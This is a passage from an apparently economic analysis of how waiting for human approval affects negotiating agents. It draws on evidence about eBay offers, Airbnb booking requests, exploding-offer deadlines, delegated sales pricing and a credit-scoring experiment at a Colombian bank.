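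A slow answer can also lose a sale before the offer expires. Slow sellers may be less keen to sell, so Fong and Waisman looked at how long the same person took to answer in a previous negotiation, with a different opponent and over a different item. Someone who was busy then is likely to be busy now, whatever the current item is worth. Their method uses only the part of the current delay that the earlier delay predicts, and assumes the earlier delay has no other connection with the new buyer's response.

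By this estimate, doubling a seller's reply time lowers the chance of a sale by 1.3 percentage points, or about 4 percent. If waiting for approval doubled a seller's usual reply time of five or six hours, the seller would lose roughly one sale in every 77 negotiations that reach a counteroffer. The effect depends on the proportional change, so going from one hour to two matters about as much as going from six to twelve. Slower sellers did get prices about 74 cents higher. Delays by buyers had no clear effect on whether the item sold.

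One explanation is that buyers take a long silence as a sign that the seller values the item highly and will not come down much. This fits the finding that long delays did less harm when the original offer arrived between midnight and 5 a.m., when the sender could assume the recipient was asleep. An agent that says it is waiting for a manager might also avoid seeming reluctant, although nobody has tested this on eBay.

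### Automatic answers

Sellers on eBay can have some offers answered immediately. Backus and colleagues describe how a seller can secretly set a price above which eBay accepts on the seller's behalf, and a lower one below which it declines. If someone lists a lamp at $100 and sets these limits at $85 and $50, eBay immediately accepts an offer of $90 and declines one of $40. Only offers between the two limits wait for the seller.

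The two limits resemble the thresholds in Liu's benchmark, but eBay's software doesn't converse, so it can't reveal them as some of Liu's agents did. A buyer could still try to find the limit by starting low and raising the offer gradually, but eBay caps the number of offers. The cap was three for each side when Backus and colleagues collected their data. Firms that worry about agents revealing their limits could also use software that doesn't converse and cap the number of offers.

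The time the limits save depends on how far apart they are. The average first offer was 61 percent of the listed price. In the lamp example, an offer at that level falls between the limits and has to wait. If the seller raised the lower limit to $65, eBay would decline that offer immediately, and the seller would lose the chance to counter at $80.

eBay warns buyers that an item stays available to others until someone pays for it, even after the seller has accepted an offer. A buyer who sets up automatic payment when making the offer gets the item as soon as the seller accepts. An agent with authority to agree but not to pay would have to wait for its principal to approve the payment while another buyer could still take the item.

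### Airbnb requests and instant booking

On Airbnb, the host usually has to approve the deal. A guest can send a non-binding inquiry or a binding booking request, and the host can refuse either. Fradkin found that hosts in a large US city rejected 36 percent of guests' first contacts in 2013 and 2014.

Delay explains only part of this. In just under 8 percent of first contacts, the place went to another guest who had asked earlier. Listings stay visible while a host and a guest settle a booking, so the longer they take, the more people ask in vain. The later guest loses out, while the host has a booking either way. In about another 15 percent, the dates had never been free and the host had not updated the calendar. In the remaining 14 percent, the host did not want that guest or that trip. Quicker replies would help only with the first of these problems.

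Airbnb lost bookings when hosts rejected guests, because many of those guests gave up. Among guests who began with a single inquiry, 51 percent of those the host rejected never sent another. Only about a third of the rejected guests eventually booked anything, compared with 75 percent of the others. Because the rejected guests may have been less serious about the trip or harder to please, Fradkin also used cases where the host's calendar was out of date, which should have little to do with the guest. By that estimate, a rejection lowered the chance of a booking by 57 percentage points, more than the simple comparison suggests.

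A supplier who repeatedly waits for a buyer's approval and is then turned down may also stop making offers. A count of expired offers would not include that loss, because the later offers are never made.

Some hosts allow *instant booking*, which confirms the stay as soon as the guest clicks. This removes the wait and the risk of rejection, but the host gives up the chance to judge the guest first. Fradkin does not estimate how many bookings instant booking adds. Simply comparing instant bookings with requests would probably exaggerate the benefit, since hosts who allow instant booking are likely to keep better calendars and be less selective about guests.

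Hosts can also pre-approve a particular guest after an inquiry, and the guest can then book without any further exchange. A firm could do the same for its buying agent by approving a supplier and a price range as soon as talks begin, before there is a final offer with a deadline. The manager would still judge the supplier, but the time she takes to reply would no longer count against the offer's deadline.

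Another option is to favor counterparts who are likely to say yes. In Fradkin's simulations, hosts accepted a 10 percent larger share of guests when listings were ranked partly by the host's probability of accepting. Similarly, a buying agent whose manager is slow to approve deals could give some preference to suppliers who hold their prices for longer.

### Where there is time to ask

Supplier quotes can stay open much longer than eBay offers. The Uniform Commercial Code is the model law on which US states base their rules for sales of goods. Under it, a merchant who promises in a signed document to hold an offer open cannot withdraw it during the stated time, up to three months. Without such a promise, a seller can generally withdraw a quote before the buyer accepts. Job offers have no standard deadline because employers set their own, and some keep it short on purpose.

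The following table compares these windows with the email data. The third column is estimated from a log-normal curve, which is commonly used to describe waits when a few are extremely long. The curve has the same median and mean as the measured email reply times, and it covers only emails that eventually get a reply. It puts 91 percent of replies within a day, close to the measured share of just over 90 percent.

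| What someone must answer | Time available | Email replies that would arrive in time | Source for the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outdated share price in a trading race | 5–10 millionths of a second | None | Aquilina and colleagues |
| Online advertising auction | About 0.1 seconds | None | Typical limit under OpenRTB |
| Electricity dispatch in the US | 5 minutes | 19% | Order 825 |
| Request for an Airbnb stay | Until another guest books | Depends on demand | Fradkin |
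| Buyer's offer on eBay | 24 hours | 91% | eBay |
| Seller's counteroffer on eBay | 96 hours | 97% | Morton |
| Signed supplier quote in the US | As stated, binding for up to 3 months | Almost all | Uniform Commercial Code |

People cannot approve individual share trades or deals for advertising space, however well the firm organises its approvals. They can only set limits beforehand and have software stop the agent when it reaches them. The same is true of electricity dispatch, where decisions come too often for people to approve each one.

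When an offer stays open for between a few minutes and several hours, whether approval arrives in time depends on how the firm handles requests. Only about 37 percent of email replies would arrive in time for an offer like the truck, which stayed open for 20 minutes. The oak needs a survival probability of 0.625, so it would have to stay on offer for about an hour and three quarters. A phone alert to a manager on duty could make the time needed much shorter. Wholesale car auctions, where staff may phone an absent seller about a bid, also fall in this range.

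If an offer is firm for a day or more, a manager can usually reply before it expires. The greater risk is that nobody answers the request at all, so having a second person take over after a few hours would help more than a faster first reply. If the offer is not firm, a rival can take it on the first day.

No one appears to have counted commercial deals by how long their offers stay open, so the share of commerce in which asking for approval is impossible, risky or easy is unknown. Millions of eBay negotiations are weak evidence about freight or factory parts. A firm can find out for its own purchases by recording when each offer expired, when the agent asked for approval, when the manager answered, and whether the manager would still have approved the offers that lapsed.

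## How firm are exploding offers and deadlines?

In many deals the other side chose the expiry time and could change it, although the calculations so far treat it as fixed. The carrier that held its truck until 14:20 might still have sold it at 14:25. A firm's losses from slow approvals therefore depend partly on why its counterparts set deadlines and what they do after one passes.

### Reasons for a short deadline

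Sometimes the seller cannot extend an offer even if it wants to, because the truck has left or the exchange has closed.

A seller may also set a short deadline to stop the buyer from looking elsewhere. *Search Deterrence* (Armstrong and Zhou, 2013) gives examples from researchers who joined sales teams to watch them work. Trainees at a vacuum cleaner company learned to tell families that company policy ruled out a second visit. A home improvement company gave a "first call discount" to customers who signed at once. Sellers like these would usually be glad to make the sale a day later.

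Other deadlines prevent the receiver from holding an offer in reserve. An employer with one vacancy who gives a candidate three weeks to decide can't offer the job to anyone else in the meantime. After the deadline, the job may still be available if the employer hasn't turned to someone else. *Delay Your Offer, Not Your Deadline*, published by the business school INSEAD, recommends making the offer later and keeping the deadline short, because a long deadline gives the other side time to search. If counterparts follow this advice, an agent that needs human approval will have no offer to submit until late in the talks, and then little time to get an answer.

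### When a short deadline pays

In Armstrong and Zhou's model, a buyer learns how much she values a seller's product and then either buys it or pays to find out what else is available. In their worked example, converted to dollars, buyers value the product at anything from zero to $1,000, with every amount equally likely. The alternative is worth anything in the same range, and checking it costs about $56. If the offer stays open, the seller's best price is $278, and 80 percent of its customers look elsewhere before coming back to buy.

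An exploding offer at $278 earns the seller the same profit as an open offer, because it wins some buyers who would have found something better and loses equally many who would have returned. In other groups of buyers, an exploding offer tends to earn more when keen buyers outnumber lukewarm ones, and an open offer earns at least as much when lukewarm buyers are more common.

Softer methods work better in this example. Charging $278 now and $399 later raises profit by about 13 percent, and so does taking an $83 deposit to hold the price. According to the published version, Armstrong and Zhou (2016), sellers can still suffer if they all discourage buyers from shopping around.

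The model assumes that every buyer can decide on the spot. If one buyer in ten has to ask someone and cannot get an answer in time, a seller making an exploding offer loses those sales and earns 10 percent less than with an open offer. A seller that knows its customers need approval therefore has a reason to give them time to get it.

Buyers set short deadlines too. *Exploding Offers* models a buyer who wants an asset that its owner must sell by a fixed date. The buyer can make an offer that stands until that date or one that lapses at once. Which offer is more likely to succeed depends on the details in such complex ways that "almost anything can occur".

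An exploding offer can help or hurt the buyer, depending on the rival bids the seller expects. Suppose the furniture maker offers $10,000 for a used milling machine, and the owner expects one rival bid next week, equally likely to be any amount up to $15,000. If the offer stays open, the owner waits, and the furniture maker gets the machine two times in three. If the offer lapses at once, the owner compares $10,000 with an average rival bid of $7,500 and accepts. But if the rival might bid up to $24,000, the average is $12,000 and the owner refuses the exploding offer, while an open one would succeed about 42 percent of the time.

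Suppose the owner sells through an agent that must ask the owner before accepting. Even with the weaker rival, the exploding offer is better for the furniture maker only if the agent has more than a two-thirds chance of getting an answer before the offer expires. If approval usually takes hours, the furniture maker should leave its offer open.

### Coming back after the deadline

A seller who sets a deadline only to discourage buyers from looking for other offers loses a sale by enforcing it. Armstrong and Zhou point out that falsely claiming an offer is about to end can still be profitable when some buyers believe it. European Union law forbids sellers from using such claims to hurry consumers, but the ban does not cover sales between businesses.

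A late buyer may find that the price has gone up. Someone who returns after looking elsewhere has probably found nothing better, and the seller can take advantage of that. In Armstrong and Zhou's example, a seller who cannot commit to a later price charges $251 at first and $286 to buyers who return. If returning takes any effort or money, the seller can charge buyers slightly more than they expected once they have made the trip. Buyers who foresee this never come back, so the offer works like an exploding one even if the seller never set a deadline.

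All this requires the seller to recognise returning buyers. *Exploding offers*, a set of slides by Armstrong and Zhou, mentions car dealers, job offers and websites that use cookies. An AI agent that has to identify itself would be easy to recognise, although returning takes it almost no effort. The seller can also infer less about the buyer's alternatives from a late approval than from a return after a search. But if the agent returns and announces that its manager has approved $2,480, the carrier learns that the firm will pay at least that much. The agent should first ask whether the truck is still available and at what price.

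It is not known how often counterparts extend deadlines when asked. *Negotiating an Exploding Offer*, a business school teaching case by Carr, Bolinger and Tocher, describes a graduate who persuades one company to move its deadline until after his interview with another, but this shows only that it can happen. People probably ask mostly when they expect a yes, so a firm could get better evidence by having its agent request more time on a random half of the offers it refers for approval. The firm could also try to accept offers that have just lapsed and record how many sellers agree. A request for more time, like a question about the price, should normally leave the existing offer open.

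### A job market in the laboratory

Short deadlines can push firms and applicants across a market to commit too early. In *Market Culture*, Niederle and Roth (2009) had students at Harvard Business School take part in a simulated job market with five firms and six applicants. Firms ranged in quality from one to five and applicants from one to six. When a firm hired an applicant, each earned points equal to the product of their qualities, so the best firm and the best applicant could earn 30 points each if they matched with each other.

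Nobody knew the applicants' quality at first. Each applicant received a random score in periods one, four and seven of a nine-period market, and the sum of the three scores determined the final ranking. Firms that hired in the first three periods had seen only one score.

Niederle and Roth compared three sets of rules. In the first, firms could make exploding offers, which applicants had to answer in the same period, and acceptances were binding. In the second, applicants could hold any offer until the end. In the third, firms could make exploding offers, but applicants could withdraw from a job they had accepted and lost one point for doing so. Each group played 20 markets in a row, and the table covers the last five, when players were experienced.

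| | Exploding offers, binding acceptance | Open offers only | Exploding offers, withdrawal allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Markets with no lasting acceptance before the final scores | 0% | 77% | 60% |
| Final offers by the two best firms made after the final scores | About 20% | 88% | 90% |
| Total earnings as a share of the maximum | 93% | 96% | 98% |

The last figure leaves out one group in which an applicant never accepted an offer. The differences in total earnings look small partly because even random pairing would have achieved 75 percent, but individual firms' earnings changed much more. With binding exploding offers, the best firm earned 16 percent less than with open offers, while the second-worst firm earned 45 percent more because it could hire good applicants before anyone knew how good they were.

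Most firms still made exploding offers when applicants could withdraw after accepting, but those offers did little harm. This supports provisional acceptance. If an agent could accept the truck at 14:01 and cancel by 14:30 for a small fee, the carrier's deadline would put little pressure on it. However, the experiment had no prices, nobody waited for approval, and withdrawing carried little penalty. A high cancellation fee would bring back much of the pressure.

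A short deadline can also hurt the party that sets it. INSEAD Knowledge's *When Deadlines Don't Work* reports on job-offer experiments by Neil Bearden, Ilia Tsetlin and Nelson Lau. Participants making an offer could demand an answer before the receiver knew whether a better alternative would arrive, or allow time to find out. A receiver who accepted could then change the payoff of the person who made the offer. Many participants chose the short deadline and earned substantially less as a result, mainly because receivers who had accepted under pressure punished them.

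A supplier who feels pressured might put other customers first. A counterpart may not expect an AI agent to react this way, unless the agent's firm tracks which sellers set short deadlines and buys less from them.

### Agreements at the last minute

Even without exploding offers, negotiators often agree only just before the deadline. In one sample of court cases, 70 percent settled in the last 30 days before trial and 13 percent on the day of trial. Roth, Murnighan and Schoumaker documented this *deadline effect* in bargaining experiments in 1988. The clustering of agreements near the deadline varied much less across experiments than other aspects of the outcome did.

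In a later experiment at Bilkent University in Turkey, pairs of students negotiated by computer over how to divide a budget, and received nothing from it if they missed the deadline. Among pairs given ten minutes, 4.5 percent failed to agree, and 41 percent of the agreements came in the last minute. Among pairs given 90 seconds, 31 percent failed, and half of the agreements came in the last five seconds. The pairs with 90 seconds still exchanged about five proposals on average, so a lack of time to type does not explain the failures.

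An agent that must ask its manager about any new terms cannot close a deal in the last five seconds. If talks end at 17:00 and the manager may take an hour to answer, the agent needs the other side's best offer by 16:00, but the other side may plan to hold it back until 16:59.

According to *Reputational Bargaining and Deadlines* (2016), negotiators hold out because they benefit from looking stubborn. Some people really are inflexible, so flexible ones imitate them and hope the other side will give in first. When neither side knows exactly when time will run out, this becomes brinkmanship.

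A model by Ma and Manove (1993), in *Bargaining with Deadlines and Imperfect Player Control*, comes closer to the problem of slow approval. Two players bargain before a deadline, but each offer takes a random time to arrive, and every delay up to some maximum is equally likely. If the maximum is ten minutes, an offer sent four minutes before the deadline has a 40 percent chance of arriving in time. The players hold back at first, then make and reject offers, and either agree late or miss the deadline, even though both would have gained from a deal.

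If approvals work the same way, faster answers may save fewer deals than the survival formulas suggest. When a firm cuts its manager's longest reply time from an hour to ten minutes, it becomes safer to make the final offer later, so negotiators may use up some of the time gained.

In Ma and Manove's model, delays affect both players, who divide the gains almost evenly on average. When only one side has to wait for approval, that side must stop bargaining earlier and the other can make the last demand, so the split may be less even.

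### Should the agent reveal its deadline?

An agent could prevent some of these failures by telling the other side early about its deadline for a final offer. *Effects of Revealing Final Deadlines on Negotiation Outcomes* reports an experiment in which negotiators did better when they revealed their final deadline, whether their alternatives to a deal were good or bad. This contradicts the usual advice to keep deadlines secret, especially when negotiating from a weak position.

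*Tik tok tactics*, from the Spanish business school Esade, explains that a final deadline puts pressure on both sides, because neither gets a deal once it has passed. A time cost that only one party pays, such as a daily storage fee, can weaken that party alone. Moore (2004), in *Myopic prediction, self-destructive secrecy, and the unexpected benefits of revealing final deadlines*, argues that negotiators prefer to keep their deadlines secret because they are short-sighted: they think of the pressure on themselves and forget that the other side, once it knows about the deadline, faces it too.

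The finding carries over to some agents that must consult. If nobody can approve a deal between 17:00 on Friday and Monday, an offer that expires on Saturday has a final deadline of 17:00 on Friday for both sides, so revealing that deadline should help. An agent that needs two hours for each answer is in a weaker position, because the other side can keep bargaining after the agent has to stop. Hiding the delay could still be worse, because a counterpart who doesn't know about it may make its best offer too late to be approved.

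A known deadline can also be a disadvantage. In the model in *Dynamic Matching and Bargaining* (Hurkens and Vulkan, 2006), traders meet in random pairs, know each other's deadlines and can look for a new partner if they fail to agree. Those with longer deadlines do better. A carrier with dozens of other shippers to choose from can similarly turn to another if talks fail. Revealing a deadline is probably safest when the counterpart would also lose a good deal if talks failed. No experiment appears to have tested this with a negotiator who has to consult.

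### Deadlines set to avoid review

A counterpart who knows how long approvals take could set deadlines that expire before approval can arrive. This doesn't help the counterpart if the offer is outside the agent's mandate, because the agent can't accept it without approval. A carrier that gives the agent two minutes to accept $2,480, for example, loses the sale.

Offers within the mandate, such as the discounted oak, are more vulnerable to short deadlines. If the manager takes two hours to reply, an agent that follows the simple rule accepts without asking whenever the offer expires in less than about two hours. A sawmill that wants to get rid of boards of the wrong grade can therefore avoid the manager's check by setting a one-hour deadline.

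The agent should treat such a deadline as evidence about the oak's quality. Suppose four in five lots are good, and sellers set a one-hour deadline on 20 percent of the good lots and 80 percent of the bad ones. Then only half of the lots with that deadline are good. At those odds accepting without asking loses money, so the agent should ask and let the offer lapse if no answer comes. Once agents do this, the short deadline no longer helps sellers get rid of bad lots.

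A firm can also write a rule about short deadlines into its agent's mandate, for example by barring the agent from accepting goods from a new supplier on less than two hours' notice. Without such a rule, a firm that keeps losing offers because of short deadlines may raise its agent's price limit, which is what an overpriced supplier would want.

### Rules that keep offers open

Some markets restrict short deadlines for everyone. By 2009, more than 350 American universities had signed a Council of Graduate Schools resolution that gives students until April 15 to answer offers. According to Niederle and Roth, students who accept an offer earlier under pressure may still withdraw their acceptance by that date. Universities therefore gain little by demanding an early answer.

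American gastroenterologists copied the idea. Hospitals had been hiring gastroenterology trainees almost two years in advance, often with exploding offers. The profession wanted to return to a central match, which assigns applicants to programmes using ranked lists from both sides, but programme directors feared that competitors would hire the best candidates first. The professional organisations then declared that applicants could resign from positions they had accepted before the match. In June 2006, 121 of 154 eligible programmes took part, and the match filled 98 percent of the positions they offered.

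Changing the date alone has less effect. In 2002, most US federal appeals judges agreed to hire law clerks a year later than before. Hiring did move later, but more offers required an immediate answer, and law students almost never go back on a promise to a judge. In a survey, students most often reported accepting a job on the first day judges could make offers.

Long deadlines suit organisations that can make many offers at once. A graduate school can usually cope with a few students more or fewer than planned. Hospitals generally could not take even one extra resident, so they had to make offers one after another. When they tried to keep offers open longer in the 1940s, they had too little time left to fill their places, and they eventually turned to a central match. A carrier with one truck has the same problem, since it cannot hold the truck for an hour for each of ten shippers in turn.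 A supplier with thousands of identical parts can keep a quote open for a day with little risk.

When no rule keeps an offer open, a buyer may be able to pay for more time. A kitchen company in Armstrong and Zhou's examples took a £50 deposit to hold its price. Suppose the manager would approve the $2,480 truck but has only a 37 percent chance of answering within 20 minutes, as in the email data. Asking her is then worth about $81 on average, out of a possible $220, so the firm could pay up to $139 for a hold that lasts until she answers. The agent could pay for the hold immediately only if its mandate includes a small budget for holding offers.

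## What do approval chains in sales and lending show?

Firms limited what their salespeople and loan officers could agree to without approval long before software could negotiate. Economists have studied these limits mainly to find out who should decide, and have seldom measured how long anyone waited for an answer.

### How a discount request moves through a firm

Suppose a salesperson is selling a packaging machine with a list price of $100,000, and a customer offers $75,000, a 25 percent discount. She can take 14 percent off without asking, and her sales manager can allow up to 20 percent. For a deeper discount, a pricing desk must also approve, and then finance. The pricing desk is a small team that checks what similar customers paid, while finance looks at the profit margin and payment terms. If finance has a question, the request goes back to the salesperson and part of the wait starts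 again.

The 14 percent figure is realistic. For *Price Delegation and Performance Pay*, Lo, Dessein and colleagues (2016) surveyed sales managers at 261 makers of industrial equipment about one salesperson each. On average, these salespeople could discount 14 percent before having to ask, and individual limits ranged from 5 to 30 percent.

No trustworthy source seems to have measured how long approval chains take. The closest figures come from *The Incentive Effect of Scores* (Paravisini and Schoar, 2015), for which a research assistant timed credit committee meetings at a Colombian bank. Without any new tools, the committees spent an average of 4.7 minutes on each loan application, and 5.4 minutes on those they then passed up to a regional manager. Nobody recorded how long the manager took to answer, but each regional manager supervised between 15 and 80 offices, so an application probably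 spent far longer in a queue than under discussion.

Whether people review a request in turn or all at once also matters. Suppose the sales manager, the pricing desk and finance each take four hours on average to answer, at the constant rate assumed earlier, and the customer will wait eight hours. If each passes the request to the next, all three answer in time in 32 percent of cases. This rises to 65 percent if the salesperson asks all three at once, but finance then spends time on discounts the sales manager would have refused.

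### What approval is for

*The Performance Impact of the Organization of Pricing in B2B Firms* (Homburg and Hahn, 2012) cites an estimate that a 1 percent price cut reduces the average large American company's profit by 12.3 percent.

A simple example gives a rough idea of how many lost sales an approval step can justify. Suppose an order costs $7,000 to supply and sells for $10,000 with approval or $9,900 without it. Approval raises the profit on each order from $2,900 to $3,000, so it pays as long as it loses fewer than one order in 30, or about 3.3 percent. Fong and Waisman estimate that an eBay seller who takes twice as long to answer loses about 4 percent of sales, which would be slightly too many. Industrial buyers may be more patient.

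Salespeople also often spend considerable time persuading their own company to allow a lower price, as Simester and Zhang (2014) note in *Why Do Salespeople Spend So Much Time Lobbying for Low Prices?* Simester told MIT News that this can still be profitable. About 72 percent of the executives they surveyed thought salespeople want prices to be too low, so a manager has reason to distrust a request for a discount. If asking is enough trouble, salespeople will do it only when they need to, and the manager can trust their requests more.

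The effort of writing a request would not deter a software agent, which can write a persuasive one in seconds. A firm that wants its agents to request approval only when it matters could limit each one to a fixed number of requests a week.

### Should salespeople set prices themselves?

*On the Optimality of Delegating Pricing Authority to the Sales Force* (Joseph, 2001) describes a 1979 survey of hospital suppliers by Stephenson, Cron and Frazier. They sorted the firms into three groups: those that required salespeople to keep to the list price, those that allowed discounts up to a set percentage, and those that let salespeople set the price. The firms that gave salespeople the least authority had the highest gross margins, and profit after paying the salespeople followed a similar pattern. Joseph doesn't report how large the differences were.

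The result fit poorly with the theory of the time, which held that salespeople should set the price if they earn a share of the margin and know their customers better than head office does. The hospital suppliers met the first condition because they paid commission on margins.

Later surveys were more favourable to delegation. *Delegation of pricing authority to the sales force* (Frenzen, Hansen and colleagues, 2010) studied 181 German machinery and electrical engineering companies and found that those that gave salespeople more authority over prices performed better. The advantage was larger in uncertain markets and where salespeople knew more about customers than their managers did.

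Homburg and Hahn report on a survey of 338 companies that supply other businesses, with independent profit figures for 124 and sales growth figures for 187. Sales grew faster where salespeople had more authority. Profit was highest at a medium level of authority, so beyond some point the extra sales probably came at prices that were too low. The survey measured authority by asking executives how far they agreed with statements such as that the sales force has much freedom over discounts. A medium level therefore doesn't correspond to any percentage, and a firm can't use the result to work out its own best discount limit.

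A model by Lo and colleagues helps explain why a middle level might be best. Suppose the packaging machine costs $40,000 to build, and customers value it at anything from $40,000 to $100,000, with every amount equally likely. The salesperson earns commission on revenue. When she knows what a customer would pay, she charges exactly that, which suits the firm too. When she doesn't know, she earns most on average by asking $50,000, because a low price makes a sale likely and she doesn't bear the cost of building the machine. The firm would rather she asked $70,000.

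The table shows the firm's average profit per customer, before it pays the salesperson, at two levels of skill. The less skilled salesperson can tell what 30 percent of customers would pay, and the more skilled one can tell for 60 percent.

| Who sets the price | Knows 30% of customers | Knows 60% of customers |
|---|---|---|
| Manager, always $70,000, no wait | $15,000 | $15,000 |
| Manager, always $70,000, and one customer in ten leaves during the wait | $13,500 | $13,500 |
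| Salesperson, no limit | $14,800 | $21,300 |
| Salesperson, but never below $65,000 | $17,600 | $20,700 |

For the first salesperson, the benefit of her knowledge and the cost of her low prices almost cancel out, and a floor of $65,000 is better than either extreme. The same floor is too high for her better-informed colleague. Waiting affects only the second row, but it makes asking the manager worse than unlimited authority, even for the less-informed salesperson. If this firm abolished approvals and its profits rose, it couldn't tell from that alone whether local knowledge or speed was responsible.

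An AI agent earns no commission, but it would have a similar bias towards low prices if its owner told it to close as many deals as possible.

### Why the surveys disagree

How much authority a firm gives its salespeople depends on things that also affect its profits. In Lo and colleagues' survey, a firm with ten more competitors typically let its salesperson discount about three percentage points more. Competition also lowers profits, so firms that give more authority could earn less even if the authority itself did no harm. Firms also gave more authority to skilled salespeople and to those who had been with the company longer, about half a percentage point for each extra year. Such people would probably earn the firm more under any rules, which makes delegation look better than it is. Nobody knows which bias was stronger in each survey.

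The products may also matter. A maker of custom machinery has to learn a lot about what each customer needs, whereas many hospital supplies are presumably standard goods whose value a head office can judge. The hospital suppliers' pay schemes add to the puzzle, because they rewarded salespeople for margins, and Homburg and Hahn found that delegation was better for profits when firms did this.

Another explanation, from Joseph, is that salespeople who can cut prices freely put less effort into selling. Finding customers who value a product highly takes work, and selling at a discount to someone less interested is easier. A price floor rules out some of those easy sales and pushes the salesperson to look for better customers. In Joseph's model, full pricing authority is best in some markets and limited authority in others, so both kinds of survey result could be right.

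None of these studies seems to have recorded how long approvals took. Lo and colleagues suggest that costly delays might be one reason firms with many competitors give salespeople more authority. But salespeople who know what rivals are offering can also respond to them better, which would produce the same pattern. In the industry they studied, a sale can take months, so a two-day wait for a manager may make little difference to the customer.

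Homburg and Hahn list faster reactions and quicker quotes among the advantages of delegation, but they take the list from earlier writing and did not test those points separately. They found that delegation raised sales growth more in markets where prices change quickly. Faster decisions could explain this, but so could salespeople knowing more than head office, whose information goes out of date sooner in such markets.

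Lo and colleagues found that firms whose technology changes quickly gave their salespeople less authority, which they attribute to head office understanding industry trends better than any one salesperson. By that reasoning, an AI agent's authority should depend on whether the agent or its manager gets information about changes first. An agent that tracks freight prices all day may have better information than its manager about today's price but worse information about a strike that starts next week.

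### Which quotes need a person

An American aluminium retailer let researchers test software that imitates its sales staff. The company sells thousands of products, often cut to order, and its salespeople set the price of each quote. In *Automating the B2B Salesperson Pricing Decisions*, Karlinsky-Shichor and Netzer built a statistical model of each salesperson from that person's past prices. The models did not use data on whether customers had accepted those prices, so each one imitates how the salesperson sets prices rather than finding the prices that work best.

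For eight business days, the company's system randomly selected which of more than 2,000 quotes would come with a price recommendation from the salesperson's own model. Salespeople could accept, adjust or ignore the recommendation. Profit per product line was $10.95, or 11 percent, higher on quotes with a recommendation.

Karlinsky-Shichor and Netzer argue that people do better with advice from a model that imitates them because the model is consistent. It applies the person's usual rule every time, while a salesperson may price the same order differently after a bad morning or give too much weight to something a customer has just said on the phone.

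The phone call sometimes matters, for instance when a customer happens to mention that an order is urgent. Karlinsky-Shichor and Netzer therefore used a model of customer demand to estimate the effect of letting software price all or some of the quotes by itself. Letting it price every quote would raise expected profit by 4.9 percent compared with the salespeople's own prices. The gain would be 7.8 percent if a second program chose which quotes to leave to the salesperson. These two figures come from simulation, while the 11 percent comes from the experiment.

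The second program mostly left complicated quotes to people, such as those with many items or with metal that needed processing. Columbia Business School's summary of the research also includes orders from new customers. A discount limit would instead send the manager a large discount on a routine repeat order, and let through an unusual order from a new customer as long as the price looked normal.

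The experiment doesn't measure the value of speed, because a salesperson handled every quote in both groups. A firm could use the same method to measure it by building a model of how a manager answers discount requests and letting the model decide all the routine ones. The firm would send half of the answers at once, chosen at random, and delay the rest for as long as the manager would have taken. Since the same model would set the prices in both halves, any difference in completed sales would come from the wait.

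### Fast replies to sales enquiries

Salespeople often cite a much larger effect from responding quickly. *The Short Life of Online Sales Leads* (Oldroyd, McElheran and Elkington, 2011) analysed 1.25 million enquiries to 42 American companies. Companies that tried to contact the customer within an hour were nearly seven times as likely to "qualify" the enquiry as those that tried an hour later, and more than 60 times as likely as those that waited a day or longer.

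Qualifying an enquiry meant having a meaningful conversation with someone who could make the decision, which is far from making a sale. Someone who has just filled in a web form is probably still at their desk thinking about the product, so an early call is more likely to reach them. We can infer little from this about a customer who has already spent weeks discussing a machine and is waiting to hear about a discount.

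The companies also chose whom to call first. Suppose sales staff reach 40 percent of serious enquirers and 4 percent of the others, no matter when they call. If they call the serious ones first, early calls will look ten times as effective as late ones, even though speed made no difference. Companies that answer faster may also handle the conversation better because they are well run.

Elkington headed InsideSales.com, a company that sold software for responding to enquiries, and the records appear to have come from its customers. The company therefore had an interest in the result, though that doesn't make the figures wrong. In a separate test, the three sent enquiries to 2,241 companies. Only 37 percent replied within an hour, and 23 percent never replied. This test is better evidence, but only of how slowly companies reply, because no real customer was waiting.

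Companies that sell quoting and approval software publish claims about deals lost to slow approvals. These claims are weak evidence, partly because the companies profit when the losses look large. Many rely on asking salespeople why they lost a deal, and salespeople are more comfortable blaming the finance department than their own pitch. Other claims compare sales before and after a firm buys the software, but firms often change their discount limits and price lists at the same time, so they can't tell which change increased sales. Vendors also tend to count the full value of each lost contract, which overstates the loss.

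A vendor could produce much better evidence by speeding up approvals for a random half of a customer's requests. The software already records when each request arrived and when someone answered it.

### A trial with credit committees in Colombia

Paravisini and Schoar ran an experiment of this kind at BancaMia, a Colombian bank that lends to small businesses, but varied information instead of speed. A committee of the loan officer, the branch manager and one or two credit specialists reviewed each application. If the committee could not decide, it could refer the application to a regional manager or send the loan officer to collect more information. Loans above eight million pesos, roughly $4,000 at the time, always went to the regional manager.

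Both ways of putting off a decision were expensive. A regional manager's base salary was four to eight times that of a loan officer. The managers' busy schedules also often delayed loans, according to *The Impact of Credit Scores on Lending in Colombia*, a summary from J-PAL, a research network that runs randomised trials.

The bank had developed a credit score that predicted the risk of default from information already in the application. Over four months in eight branches, the research assistant used a computer to assign each application at random to one of three groups when the committee began to discuss it. For 335 applications, the committee decided as before, without a score. For 563, it received the score at the start. For the other 523, it had to make a provisional decision first, knowing that it would then see the score and could change its mind.

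| | Without a score | Estimated change with a score |
|---|---|---|
| Committee decided the application itself | 89.0% | up 4.6 percentage points |
| Committee referred it to the regional manager | 4.8% | down 2.3 percentage points |
| Committee asked for more information | 6.3% | down 1.7 percentage points |
| Average time spent on an application | 4.7 minutes | up 0.76 minutes |

Referrals to the manager therefore fell by about 48 percent, though the true reduction could plausibly be anywhere from 10 to 87 percent because the committees without scores referred only 16 applications. The four-month average probably understates the effect, because the committees seem to have learned to guess the scores. By the third month they decided just as many applications without a score as with one.

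Committees spent the extra time mainly on difficult applications. Spending less than a minute more in the meeting saved some applicants a wait for a regional manager, which is worthwhile if the decisions are sound.

After a year, 9.5 percent of borrowers in the group without scores were more than 30 days behind on their payments, compared with about 9 percent in the groups with scores. Chance could easily explain that difference. Paravisini and Schoar also compared the eight branches with eight similar ones that had no scores. Defaults fell by 1.2 percentage points in the branches with scores, though the evidence is only moderately strong, and the number of loans did not change noticeably.

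The committees almost never rejected applications, turning down only 0.3 percent of those they decided without scores. But they changed the amount of many loans, and the approved amount differed from the request by $266 on average, about 17 percent of a typical request. A manager who approves nearly everything an AI agent proposes may likewise be making useful changes to the terms, so a firm should count changes as well as refusals.

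In the group that had to decide before seeing the score, about three quarters of the increase in decisions came at the provisional stage, when the committee knew no more than it would have without a score. Some of the earlier referrals therefore had little to do with missing information. Committee members earned the same bonus whether they or the manager decided, so they had no financial reason to decide hard cases themselves. They may also have felt safer deciding when they would soon have a score to justify the decision. Paravisini and Schoar could not establish which explanation was right.

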